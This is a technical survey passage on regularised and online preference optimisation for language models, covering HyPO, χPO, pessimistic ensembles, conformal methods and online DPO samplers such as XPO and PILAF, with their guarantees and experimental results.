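These results fit the theory, but the policies were very far from the reference. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a divergence of 49 is more than 0.9 per token. A response with the average log-ratio is e^49, or about 2 × 10^21, times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy. A coverage guarantee with a constant that large is too weak to be useful in practice, so the bound does not explain HyPO's better win rate. Both methods used β = 0.05, and the comparison does not show whether DPO with a larger β would have done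 as well.

HyPO's win rate was still below PPO's. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage may not explain everything, and suggest that a separate reward model might generalise better. HyPO is also slower than DPO because it has to generate text, and its summarisation runs took four to five hours, compared with one to two for DPO.

A second experiment trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, the length-adjusted win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, the average score was 8.10 before training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO. In this experiment HyPO also penalized long responses and DPO did not, so HyPO's gains over DPO can't be credited to the KL term alone.

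All of these are small experiments from 2024. Researchers have continued to use the design. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm* applies it in an online version of its method ComPO, which combines fixed preference pairs with a reverse KL term on unlabelled samples, but this does not independently test HyPO's results. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) doesn't test them either. It reports gains over DPO for a different method also called HyPO, which changes how DPO uses the reference policy on pairs where the reference favours the rejected response.

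## Regularisers that guard against poor coverage

A KL term such as HyPO's pulls every response towards its reference probability, regardless of how well the data cover that response. Pessimism is more selective because it lowers each response's estimated reward by the amount that the estimate could be wrong.

### Marking down uncertain rewards

Suppose annotators compare response A with a baseline answer 1,000 times and response B with the same baseline four times. The baseline has a reward of zero. B is worse than the baseline and wins only 40% of such comparisons, but it still has an 18% chance of winning at least three of the four, and in this example it does.

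| Response | Wins | Estimated reward | Standard error | Estimate minus one standard error | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 of 1,000 | 0.847 | 0.069 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| B | 3 of 4 | 1.099 | 1.155 | −0.056 | −0.405 |

A method that uses the estimates alone picks B and earns 1.25 less than with A. A pessimistic method compares the values in the fifth column instead and picks A.

The same reasoning works for whole policies. Let J(π) be the true average reward of a policy and J_low(π) a cautious estimate that never exceeds it. If π̂ is the policy with the highest cautious estimate, then for any other policy π*,

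J(π̂) ≥ J_low(π̂) ≥ J_low(π*) = J(π*) − [J(π*) − J_low(π*)].

The loss is at most the bracketed term, which is the uncertainty about π* alone. Pessimistic methods can therefore have guarantees that require the data to cover only π* (*single-policy concentrability*), while methods that optimise their estimates without allowing for uncertainty need the data to cover every policy. A pessimistic method would miss B if B were excellent, but four labels aren't enough to identify an excellent response reliably.

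The uncertainty is hard to measure for a language model. The pessimistic algorithm of Zhu and colleagues uses a formula that applies only when rewards are linear in known features. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) look for a penalty on the policy that provides the same pessimism.

### Why a KL penalty is too weak

A KL penalty lets the ratio z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) grow exponentially with the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, z can reach e^10, or about 22,000.

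If the reward model wrongly gives a score of 1 to a response with a reference probability of 0.00001, and 0 to every other response, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient 0.1 produces that response 18% of the time. A dataset of 10,000 responses sampled from the reference policy would probably not contain it. The optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference is only 1.6 nats.

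Huang and colleagues measure coverage by the average ratio over the policy's own responses,

C(π) = E_{y∼π}[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ],

which equals the average of z² over the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a reward model with a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference policy's responses has an average error of at most √C(π) · ε on those of π. In the example C(π) is about 3,260, so the error could be 57 times as large as on the data. The KL divergence depends on the logarithm of z and hardly registers this.

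The *chi-squared divergence* does increase with C(π). It is half the average of (z − 1)² over the reference policy's responses, which equals (C(π) − 1)/2. Penalising it therefore penalises C(π), which determines how far the reward model can be trusted. With rewards between 0 and R, the optimal ratio is at most 1 + R/β, which is 11 in the example instead of 22,000.

### Deriving χPO

Huang and colleagues turn this penalty into a DPO-style method called χPO. The derivation replaces one function in DPO's.

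1. Take any penalty of the form β E_ref[f(z)], where f is convex. If the optimal policy gives every response a positive probability, its ratios satisfy r(x,y) = β f′(z) + a constant for the prompt. Wang, Jiang and colleagues proved this in *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023). For the KL divergence, f(z) = z log z and f′(z) = log z + 1, which gives DPO.

2. For the chi-squared divergence, f(z) = ½(z − 1)² and f′(z) = z − 1. This slope is finite at z = 0, so the optimal policy can give poor responses a probability of exactly zero, and the equation fails for them.

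3. Add the two penalties. The *mixed* divergence has f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z, and its slope is φ(z) = z + log z. Since φ(z) falls to minus infinity as z approaches zero, the optimum keeps every probability positive.

4. Substitute βφ(z) for the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss. The constant for the prompt cancels, as it does in DPO.

The result is

L_χPO = −E log σ( clip[ βφ(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − βφ(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ] ),

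where the clip limits the difference to the range from −2R to 2R. Once the difference for a pair passes 2R the loss is flat, so a single label can no longer push the margin towards infinity. The loss uses the same four log-probabilities per pair as DPO and adds practically no computation.

The same β imposes a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO. In the South African president example with β = 1, the Ramaphosa answer has probability 0.5 at DPO's optimum and 0.32 at χPO's.

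The logarithm in φ is needed only for the derivation. Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee for z + γ log z with any γ in (0, 1].

### The single-policy guarantee

The guarantee assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, rewards between 0 and R, and pairs in which both responses come from the reference policy. The policy class must contain the optimum of the mixed objective, and within the class the implicit reward gaps must not exceed some limit V. For n comparisons and a class of |Π| policies, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor, every comparator π* satisfies

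J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ V e^(2R) √( C(π*) log(|Π|/δ) / n ) + β C(π*) + V² e^(4R) log(|Π|/δ) / (β n).

J is the average reward without a penalty. The second term is the loss from too much caution, and it grows with β. The third is the loss from trusting the reward too much, and it shrinks as β grows. A suitable β makes both comparable to the first term.

The coverage of the learned policy appears nowhere in the bound. Huang and colleagues first show that the χPO policy is the optimum of the mixed objective for its own implicit reward. That reward may overrate the policy by up to √C(π̂) · ε, but the penalty takes off about βC(π̂)/2, and

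√C(π̂) · ε − β C(π̂)/2 ≤ ε²/(2β)

however large C(π̂) is. A KL penalty doesn't give this cancellation, because C(π̂) can be enormous when the divergence is small.

The best β for this bound depends on C(π*), which is unknown, and choosing β without it makes the bound proportional to C(π*) instead of its square root. The factor e^(2R) is also large. If the best response beats the worst 99% of the time, R is at least ln 99, and the number of comparisons needed contains the factor e^(4R), which is at least 99⁴, or about 96 million. This kind of exponential factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model, because near-unanimous labels contain little information about the size of a reward gap. Huang and colleagues note that it appears in all earlier work too.

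The limit V caps every ratio in the class at roughly V/β. Huang and colleagues argue that a developer loses nothing by discarding policies that break this cap, because the mixed optimum always obeys it. DPO can't use such a cap, because a class that contains the KL optimum has to allow ratios as large as e^(R/β). Huang and colleagues also analyse a two-stage version with a separate reward model, which doesn't need V.

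The cap of 1 + R/β applies to a whole response, so it is strict for long ones. With a cap of 11, a policy can make each token of a 100-token response at most 2.4% more likely on average.

### An example where no β rescues DPO

Huang and colleagues compare the two methods on a problem with one prompt and four responses. The safe response has a true reward of ½ and a reference probability of ½. Two rare responses each have a reference probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. The learner knows that one of them has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but not which is which. The fourth response is common and has a reward of 0.

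There is at least a 6% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Both candidate rewards then fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one. The table shows how much reward each method loses in that case, compared with always giving the safe response, when n = 1,000.

| β | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.478 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.022 |
| 0.15 | 0.030 | 0.068 |

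At β = 0.05, DPO cuts the probability of the safe response from 0.5 to 0.04 and nearly always gives the worthless rare response. It also makes every response in the data less likely, which is called likelihood displacement. χPO raises the safe response's probability to 0.99. A larger β prevents DPO's failure but keeps the policy near the reference, so it often gives the worthless common response. DPO does better than χPO at β = 0.15, but no β brings it close to χPO's best result.

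Adding a second prompt makes the contrast rigorous. DPO's loss is then at least of order 1/log n for every β, while χPO's is of order 1/√n. Starting from n comparisons, halving the 1/√n rate takes 4n comparisons, while halving the 1/log n rate takes n².

### χPO on summarisation

The evidence from language models is limited. Huang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on the TL;DR summarisation data and had GPT-4o judge its summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three runs.

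| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

χPO is far more tolerant of a badly chosen β or too much training. But the best settings of the two methods differ by less than one point, well within the error. Comparing them at equal β also favours χPO when the penalty is weak, because its penalty is stronger at any given β, and the trained χPO policies did stay closer to the reference. A developer who already tunes β and stops DPO after one pass would gain little here.

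### DPO with a supervised term

Three papers from 2024 justify adding a supervised term to the DPO loss, one of the remedies for likelihood displacement, as a form of pessimism: *Provably mitigating overoptimization in RLHF* by Liu, Lu and colleagues, *Value-incentivized preference optimization* by Cen, Mei and colleagues, and *Robust preference optimization through reward model distillation* by Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues. Huang and colleagues set out the shared argument, which starts from a game between the policy and an adversary who picks the reward:

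maximise over π the minimum over r of  α( E_{y∼π, y′∼π_ref}[r(x,y) − r(x,y′)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + L_BT(r).

L_BT(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss on the data. The adversary's objective is to make the policy look no better than the reference, but a reward that contradicts the labels raises this loss. In the opening example, lowering A's reward would contradict hundreds of labels, while lowering B's would contradict only three. The weight α sets how much the adversary can contradict the labels.

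This game is hard to solve for a language model, so the derivation swaps the order and lets the adversary choose first.

1. For a fixed r, the best policy π_r has the familiar closed form, and its penalised reward is β log Z(x).

2. The adversary therefore minimises α( β log Z(x) − E_ref[r(x,y)] ) + L_BT(r), averaged over prompts.

3. Writing the reward as β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x) makes log Z(x) cancel. Up to a constant, what remains is

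   L_DPO(π) − αβ E_{y∼π_ref}[log π(y|x)].

The second part is a supervised fine-tuning loss on the reference policy's responses. In practice, developers often apply it to the preferred responses instead. DPO already computes the log-probabilities of those responses, so the loss adds almost no computation.

The swap in the middle is valid when the reward class is *convex*, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its rewards. Linear rewards form a convex class, but neural networks of a fixed size generally don't, because averaging the outputs of two networks usually takes a larger network. Liu, Lu and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for the original game with any reward class, but it carries over to the simple loss only if the class is convex. Cen and colleagues work with linear rewards. Huang and colleagues describe their guarantee as similar, but *Provably avoiding over-optimization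 in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), which introduces the ensemble method discussed below, finds that it still contains an all-policy term.

The four-response problem shows how the method can fail without convexity. The class contains two rewards, which differ only in which rare response is good. If neither response appears in the data, both rewards fit the labels equally well. The supervised term is also the same for both, because the rare responses have the same reference probability and swapping them doesn't change it. The method may therefore return the same bad policy as DPO, for every α. Huang and colleagues prove that its loss is at least a constant when β ≤ 1/(2 log n) and at least of order 1/log n otherwise.

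A convex class would also contain the average of the two rewards, which scores both rare responses at ½. The adversary would choose this average, and the policy would then gain nothing by favouring the worthless response over the safe one.

The proof relies on a class of two rewards and an unlucky tie, so it is weak evidence of how often the supervised term fails in real training. But it shows that the published guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks without further assumptions.

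### PEPO, an ensemble that needs no data distribution

χPO's guarantee requires the compared responses to come from the reference policy, and the guarantee for the supervised term requires a known policy that the data cover well. Many datasets satisfy neither. The responses in UltraFeedback come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities outside developers can't compute. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose a method called PEPO that works without them.

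PEPO splits the dataset into equal parts and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each, as a small adapter on the same base model. It then corrects the policies' probabilities to a common scale and makes the final probability of each response proportional to the lowest of them. A response is therefore likely only if every policy gives it a relatively high probability.

The training loss also has a small shift that makes each member more cautious. In the theoretical version, a response that won w of N comparisons counts as having won w of N + 2. Suppose the opening example is split in half, so that B wins both its comparisons in one half and one of two in the other. With the shift, B's estimated rewards are 0 and −1.10, while A's is 0.83 in both halves, so B's worst case is now far below A's.

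Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for tabular policies. With |X| prompts, |A| possible responses and N comparisons, the loss in the penalised objective is at most of order

√( C* e^R |X| |A|² / N ),

leaving out logarithmic factors and powers of R. C* is the comparator's coverage under the unknown data distribution, and nobody has to know it to run the method. The factor e^R is also much milder than the e^(4R) that χPO's bound puts inside the root. On the other hand, χPO's bound for tabular policies grows with |A| instead of |A|².

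Neither tabular bound is useful for text, because the number of possible responses is far too large. For a single prompt with 10^94 possible responses, the theorem would also require an ensemble of about 1,500 members at δ = 0.05, while the experiments use two or three. Barla and colleagues consider the main open problem to be extending the result to general policy classes without knowledge of the data distribution.

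Training takes little extra work, since each member trains on only its own part of the data and the members can train in parallel. Generating text takes more, because every member has to evaluate it. Sampling exactly from the final policy means drawing a response from one member and accepting it with a probability that depends on the others, which takes many attempts when they disagree. A less compute-intensive version combines the members at each token, but it only approximates the policy in the theorem. PEPO also doesn't produce a single set of weights, so Barla and colleagues recommend it only as the last step of training.

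In the experiments, models were trained on UltraFeedback and scored by their win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell, and the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not its best. The win rate of token-level PEPO levelled off instead of falling. The table compares each method at its best epoch.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised term |
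|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1 ± 1.5% | 70.7 ± 1.6% | 69.7 ± 1.6% |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2 ± 1.2% | 82.8 ± 1.3% | 72.4 ± 1.6% |

They also report good results with a 34-billion-parameter model. The comparison uses a setting where χPO's main assumption fails, which is realistic but favours PEPO. It also compares an ensemble with single models, so part of the gain could come from combining several policies rather than from pessimism. Testing an ensemble that averages its members instead of taking the minimum would help separate the two effects.

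### LatentCP-DPO and conformal prediction

*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty with *conformal prediction*, which turns any model's predictions into sets that contain the true outcome with a chosen frequency. For pairwise comparisons, the method has four steps.

1. Train an ordinary DPO policy, the pilot, on part of the labelled data.

2. Use the rest of the labels to see how often the pilot is surprised, and set a threshold so that a new label falls inside the predicted set with probability at least 1 − γ. The set for a pair can contain one winner, both possible winners or neither.

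3. Convert the set into a range of plausible reward gaps. If it names one winner, the range includes every gap that gives this response a win rate of at least 1 − γ/α, where α is the tolerated error rate for the range. Otherwise every gap is plausible.

4. Train the final policy on new, unlabelled pairs, maximising the expected log-likelihood under the least favourable gap in each range.

With one named winner, the objective for a pair is log σ(h) − (γ/α) · max(h, 0), where h is the implicit reward of the named winner minus that of the other response. If γ is less than half of α, the objective peaks where the predicted win rate is 1 − γ/α. With α = 0.30 and γ = 0.04, the target win rate is 87%, whereas DPO would push the win rate towards 100% on a single label. When the set contains both winners or neither, the target is an even split.

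The true gap lies in the range with probability at least 1 − α if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the calibration pairs are exchangeable with new ones, meaning that their order carries no information. This guarantee is an average over pairs, so it may not hold for each kind of prompt.

The guarantee for the final policy is the sum of three errors, which come from the limits of the policy class, the conformal ranges and the finite number of unlabelled pairs, multiplied by a coverage coefficient. This coefficient is a maximum over all policies in the class and depends on the responses each would produce, so the guarantee is not a single-policy one like χPO's. The method treats uncertain labels cautiously on pairs like those in its data, but it has no separate protection against responses outside them.

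Liu, Xu and colleagues also prove that in some Bradley-Terry problems, caution keeps the loss above a fixed floor however many unlabelled pairs the developer adds. In a synthetic test, the loss fell from 0.00057 with 128 pairs to 0.000027 with about a million, almost exactly the predicted floor.

LatentCP-DPO's gains on language models are modest. With Qwen3-8B and rankings of six responses from the Nectar dataset, its accuracy on pairs was 66.6%, against 66.5% for DPO, and its sets of plausible rankings were 2.8% smaller on average. A reward model gave its generated answers a score of 0.1247, against 0.1238 for DPO's. The difference was clearest when the researchers flipped 20% of the training labels for a model with half a billion parameters. Between the fourth and eighth epochs, DPO's test accuracy fell from 57.1% to 54.1%, while LatentCP-DPO's stayed near 57.4%.

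The method needs two rounds of policy training and a set of labels reserved for calibration. With rankings, each training step also includes an optimisation over the 720 possible orders of six responses. The study used 24 A100 GPUs for all the methods it compared.

### When preferences have no reward behind them

All these guarantees assume that a reward explains the preferences. When no reward does, a natural goal is the policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, as in Nash learning. Huang and colleagues prove that data covering this policy is no longer enough to guarantee learning it.

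A small example shows why. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B with probability ½ each and never gives C, and the data show that A and B tie. There are two possibilities for C:

- A beats C 75% of the time, and C always beats B. Then A is the policy to find.
- B beats C 75% of the time, and C always beats A. Then B is.

The right answer has a coverage ratio of only 2 in both cases, but we can't tell the cases apart by comparing A with B, however many comparisons we collect. The best policy when the case is unknown gives each response a third of the time, and in either case some opponent still beats it 58% of the time. This problem can't arise under Bradley-Terry, because if A and B tie, they must do equally well against C.

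The theorem of Huang and colleagues has the same form. It describes two problems in which the winning policy has a coverage ratio of at most 2. For any algorithm and any number of comparisons, the best opponent in at least one of these problems beats the learned policy about 53% of the time or more on average. To know that a policy is safe, the learner needs data about its strongest opponents as well as about the policy itself.

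Huang and colleagues give an iterative version of χPO that first learns a preference model and then repeatedly improves the policy against its own earlier versions. Its guarantee requires that, for every policy, the data cover some opponent that does nearly as well against that policy as the best opponent does. Covering every policy would be sufficient but isn't necessary.

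## Collecting new comparisons during training

Online methods collect new comparisons while the policy trains, so the data can include responses from the policy that nobody had compared before. A regulariser cannot supply judgements that are missing from a fixed dataset.

### The loop and the source of its labels

Online DPO starts from the reference policy and repeats four steps.

1. Draw a prompt and sample two responses from the current policy.
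2. Ask a judge which response is better.
3. Add the comparison to the dataset.
4. Minimise the DPO loss on the dataset to get the next policy, keeping the original reference policy in the loss.

*Iterative* DPO does the same in only a few rounds, each with a large batch of comparisons. Xiong, Dong and colleagues note in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that the developers of Claude and Llama 2 collected human labels this way, roughly every week. The Llama 2 team began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and collected about 1.4 million new ones.

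The judge may be a person or a reward model. A person's label adds information about what people want, but a fixed reward model's label does not, so Xiong and colleagues classify PPO with a fixed reward model as offline learning. DPO still does better on fresh samples that a reward model has labelled than on the original pairs, and Xiong and colleagues suggest that reward models generalise better than policies from the same number of labels. Fresh samples can also help without labels, as in HyPO.

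The theorems on online learning below assume that new labels follow the true preference probabilities. Kim and colleagues point out that if the judge has different preferences, the policy converges to those instead. Both groups used reward models as judges in their language-model experiments, so these experiments test how well a policy learns a reward model's preferences.

### Learning in batches

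Xiong and colleagues analyse the loop for rewards that are linear in d known features, with Bradley-Terry labels and the usual KL penalty. In each round, two policies supply the responses for a batch of m comparisons. The *main agent* is the best policy according to the current reward estimate. The *enhancer* is chosen only to make the comparisons informative, so its quality doesn't matter.

To choose the enhancer, the algorithm keeps track of the feature differences that annotators have already judged. If v is the difference between two responses' features, the uncertainty about their reward gap is proportional to

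√(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v),  where Σ = λI + the sum of v vᵀ over past comparisons.

Suppose λ = 1 and annotators have judged 99 pairs that differ by one unit in one feature and not at all in a second. For a new pair that differs by one unit in only one of these features, the uncertainty is 0.1 if it is the first feature and 1 if it is the second. The enhancer therefore favors responses that differ from the main agent's in the second feature, but it may move away from the main agent only as far as the expected information justifies the KL divergence.

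With high probability, the optimal policy is always among the enhancer's options. So if even the most informative option has little uncertainty relative to the main agent, the main agent must be close to optimal. Large uncertainty can't persist, because each comparison in an uncertain direction enlarges Σ in that direction. After about d log d rounds of d/ε² comparisons each, the main agent from at least one round comes within ε of the best penalised objective, leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for the range of rewards. With 100 features, that is roughly 650 rounds, far more than developers run. The result doesn't require the starting data to cover anything.

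If the starting data already cover the optimal policy well, the enhancer can be the reference policy. Otherwise developers have to improvise, because nobody has a formula for the uncertainty of a neural network. According to Xiong and colleagues, the Claude team compared checkpoints from different stages of training, and the Llama 2 team varied the sampling temperature. Developers can also use the best of n samples according to a reward model, which keeps the KL divergence from the main agent below log n − (n−1)/n, or about 1.2 for n = 8.

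### Why passive sampling can miss a good response

Most online DPO samples both responses from the current policy. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) call this passive exploration and prove that it can fail for a very long time.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the reference policy gives A with probability one in a million. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by e^20 and gives it 99.8% of the time. Online DPO starts at the reference policy, so both samples are almost certainly B, and comparing B with itself provides no information. After 10,000 rounds, the chance that A has appeared at least once is only 2%.

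Xie and colleagues prove a general result: for any β below about 0.087, there is a two-response problem where, with constant probability, every policy online DPO produces in the first ½exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8. Offline DPO and RLHF with PPO fail on the same problem. PPO trains on text generated from the current policy, but this doesn't help when that policy never produces the good response.

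### XPO and the optimistic term

Their remedy, exploratory preference optimization (XPO), makes two changes to online DPO. It samples one response from the current policy and the other, ỹ, from the reference policy. It also adds a term to the loss:

L_XPO(π) = α Σ_i log π(ỹ_i|x_i) + the DPO loss summed over all comparisons so far.

Minimising the new term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy produces, which leaves more probability for other responses. In the example, pairs of identical responses give the same DPO loss under every policy, so the new term alone determines the update, and it moves probability from B to A. The next round probably compares A with B. A wins 73% of such comparisons, so the DPO loss soon favours A too. If A had been worse than B, the labels would have lowered A's probability again.

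Online methods based on *optimism* use the supervised term from the pessimistic offline methods with its sign reversed. The term then favours reward functions under which the best policy gains a lot over the reference, rather than a little. This makes sense online because the learner can test those reward functions with new comparisons, and either earns the reward or finds out that the estimate was wrong.

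XPO's guarantee depends on *coverability*, the coverage ratio that the best possible data distribution could achieve for every policy in the class. In the example it is at most 2, because a dataset with equal amounts of A and B would cover everything, while coverage by the reference policy is a million. After T rounds, the best policy found is within about

e^(2R) √( C_cov log|Π| / T )

of the optimum, leaving out logarithmic and polynomial factors, where C_cov is the coverability, |Π| the number of policies in the class and R the range of rewards. There is no factor of e^(1/β).

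But coverability is small only if the policy class is restricted. For an unrestricted class, it equals the number of possible responses, because nothing learned about one response applies to another. The right α also depends on C_cov, which a developer doesn't know. Xie and colleagues expect the loss to become harder to minimise as β shrinks. They report that XPO matched other online DPO variants with significantly fewer comparisons, but describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

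### When greedy sampling is enough

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an algorithm that samples one response from the best policy for the current estimate and one from the reference policy, with no bonus for uncertainty. The paper proves that the algorithm's *regret*, the total shortfall in the penalised objective over T rounds, grows only as log T.

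The KL penalty helps in two ways. First, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, any policy that could be optimal gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its probability under the reference policy. The reference therefore covers all these policies up to a known factor, and the learner can't permanently overlook a response that matters. Second, the penalty reduces the effect of small reward errors. A policy's shortfall equals β times its KL divergence from the optimum, which for small errors is proportional to the square of the error. Squared errors fall as 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over a million rounds is about 14. Without the penalty, the shortfall in the usual guarantees is proportional to the error itself, which falls as 1/√t, and the sum of 1/√t over the same rounds is about 2,000.

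The two results are compatible because the bound of Wu and colleagues contains the factor e^(1/β).

| β | Rounds for which online DPO can fail (Xie and colleagues) | Factor in the greedy regret bound (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 4.9 × 10^8 |
| 0.02 | 259 | 5.2 × 10^21 |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | 2.7 × 10^43 |

For a fixed β and enough rounds, greedy sampling is as good as any more elaborate method. At the small β that developers use, it may need more rounds than they can run, although the gap between the columns is so large that greedy sampling could do much better than its guarantee. Wu and colleagues found it statistically comparable to the more elaborate methods in simulations.

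Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves a still better rate under a weaker criterion, evaluating only the response that the learned reward ranks highest rather than the whole policy. By this measure, the total loss of greedy online RLHF, and of an equivalent form of online DPO, stays below a constant however long training lasts. With n offline comparisons sampled from the reference policy, the expected loss falls exponentially in n.

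These results depend on a gap between the best response and the rest. Kang assumes that this gap is at least some fixed amount for every prompt, under every reward in the class. A reward that picks the wrong response must then also fit the comparisons noticeably worse, and the chance that the learner chooses it anyway shrinks exponentially as data accumulate. A good answer usually has many paraphrases that are almost equally good, which the assumption rules out, though Kang considers it realistic because users can't perceive tiny differences. The constant in the exponential rate also depends on coverage. In the example above, where A has a probability of one in a million, a learner still needs hundreds of thousands of comparisons before it has any evidence about A.

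### Coverage that improves with the policy

None of this explains why plain online DPO so often beats offline DPO in practice. Kim and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on exploration. A slightly better policy produces responses closer to those of the optimal policy, so the next batch of comparisons is more informative, and training on it improves the policy further.

They study policies whose log-ratios to the reference are linear in known features, with Bradley-Terry labels and a policy class that contains the optimum. Each round trains a new policy on the latest batch alone. If r_k is the distance of the parameters from the optimum after k rounds, then up to constants and logarithms

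r_{k+1}² ≈ A · C(r_k) / n,

where n is the batch size, A collects factors such as the number of features, and C(r) is the worst coverage of the optimal policy by any policy within distance r of it. C(r) starts at 1 and in the worst case grows as e^(2r).

Suppose training starts at a distance of 3 and the batch is large enough that A/n = 0.01. In the worst case for coverage, the distance falls to 2.01, 0.75, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.11 over five rounds. An offline learner that keeps sampling from the starting policy would need the equivalent of about 315 batches to get as close. With batches less than about 45% as large, however, the bound after one round would be no better than the starting distance, so the argument could not guarantee any progress.

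In general the error falls exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a floor of order 1/√n. To come within ε of the optimal parameters when β is about 1/R, where R bounds the size of the parameters, the number of comparisons is of order

- C/ε² for offline DPO
- the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε) for online DPO

where C is the coverage at the start. With C = 100,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is a billion comparisons against about a million, ignoring constants. Online DPO still pays for poor coverage once, in its early batches, so the result doesn't contradict Xie and colleagues. Under a somewhat stronger assumption on C, the best schedule uses large batches at the start, when coverage is poor, smaller ones in the middle, and a large one at the end for precision.

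### A design with two rounds

Kim and colleagues also propose avoiding the dependence on C by drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution. They choose the fixed distribution before training so that every feature direction is measured.

The method makes this choice using *G-optimal design*, a statistical technique for choosing an experiment's measurements to minimise the largest uncertainty of any prediction. It first finds a G-optimal design over the responses to each prompt. It then measures each response's features relative to the average under that design, and uses a second design to decide how often each prompt should appear.

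After the first round, the fixed half of the data guarantees a policy with good coverage. The second round samples from that policy, which makes the estimate accurate on the responses the optimal policy is likely to generate. Two batches of order dR²/ε² are enough, and their size doesn't depend on C. The method of Xiong and colleagues needs about d log d rounds and must recompute its enhancer in each.

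For language models, this design is still only a proposal. It requires a fixed feature map and an optimisation over the possible responses to every prompt, and annotators might have to judge strange texts chosen only for their features. Kim and colleagues don't include it in their experiments.

### What the experiments compare

Those experiments tested ordinary online DPO. On TL;DR summarisation with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, online DPO kept improving over five rounds, with a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model as judge. Offline DPO trained for five epochs on the pairs from the first round, and levelled off early or got worse. The online runs had both newer samples and five times as many labelled pairs, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

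Before training on UltraFeedback prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Online DPO raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three rounds, while three epochs of offline DPO raised it to 41.3%. Offline DPO did slightly better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, scoring 57.2% against 55.5% for online DPO.

Tang and colleagues ran a more controlled study in 2024, which Xie and colleagues cite among the evidence that offline DPO suffers from a lack of on-policy samples. Its title is *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, so that neither method could win just by moving further, and online training came out clearly ahead. They then tested five explanations:

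- the offline data cover too few responses
- the offline responses are of poor quality
- offline training produces policies that are worse at telling good responses from bad
- the fault lies in contrastive losses, which push one response up and another down
- the policy network is too small

Neither coverage nor quality could convincingly explain the gap on its own. The offline policies classified pairs better but generated worse text, so the gap could not be explained by a poorer ability to tell responses apart. This agrees with the earlier finding that ranking accuracy and win rate no longer move together once a policy is far from its reference. The gap also persisted with a non-contrastive loss and with larger networks.

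The finding on coverage fits poorly with a theory that explains everything through coverage. It doesn't refute the theory, because Kim and colleagues measure coverage by features and let it change from round to round, which is hard to reproduce in a single fixed dataset.

### PILAF and the direction of the update

Even with perfect coverage, the DPO update points in a slightly wrong direction when both responses are sampled from the current policy. In 2025 Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues proposed PILAF (policy-interpolated learning for aligned feedback), a sampler that corrects this. Their argument compares two gradients, using Δr* for the true reward gap in a pair and Δr̂ for the implicit one.

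1. The gradient of the true penalised objective is an average over pairs from the current policy, in which each pair counts in proportion to its error, Δr* − Δr̂.

2. In the DPO gradient each pair counts in proportion to σ(Δr*) − σ(Δr̂). For small errors this is σ′(Δr̂) times the reward error.

3. The slope σ′ is 0.25 when the implicit gap is 0 but only 0.045 when it is 3. DPO therefore gives pairs with a wide gap too little weight, by a factor of 5.5 in this case.

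4. To compensate, the sampler should draw each pair more often by the factor 1/σ′(z) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z), where z is the implicit gap.

PILAF's sampling method follows from the three terms of that sum. It draws about half of the pairs from the current policy π as usual. For each remaining pair, it draws one response from a policy proportional to π · (π/π_ref)^β, which exaggerates what training has changed so far, and the other from a policy proportional to π · (π_ref/π)^β, which partly undoes those changes.

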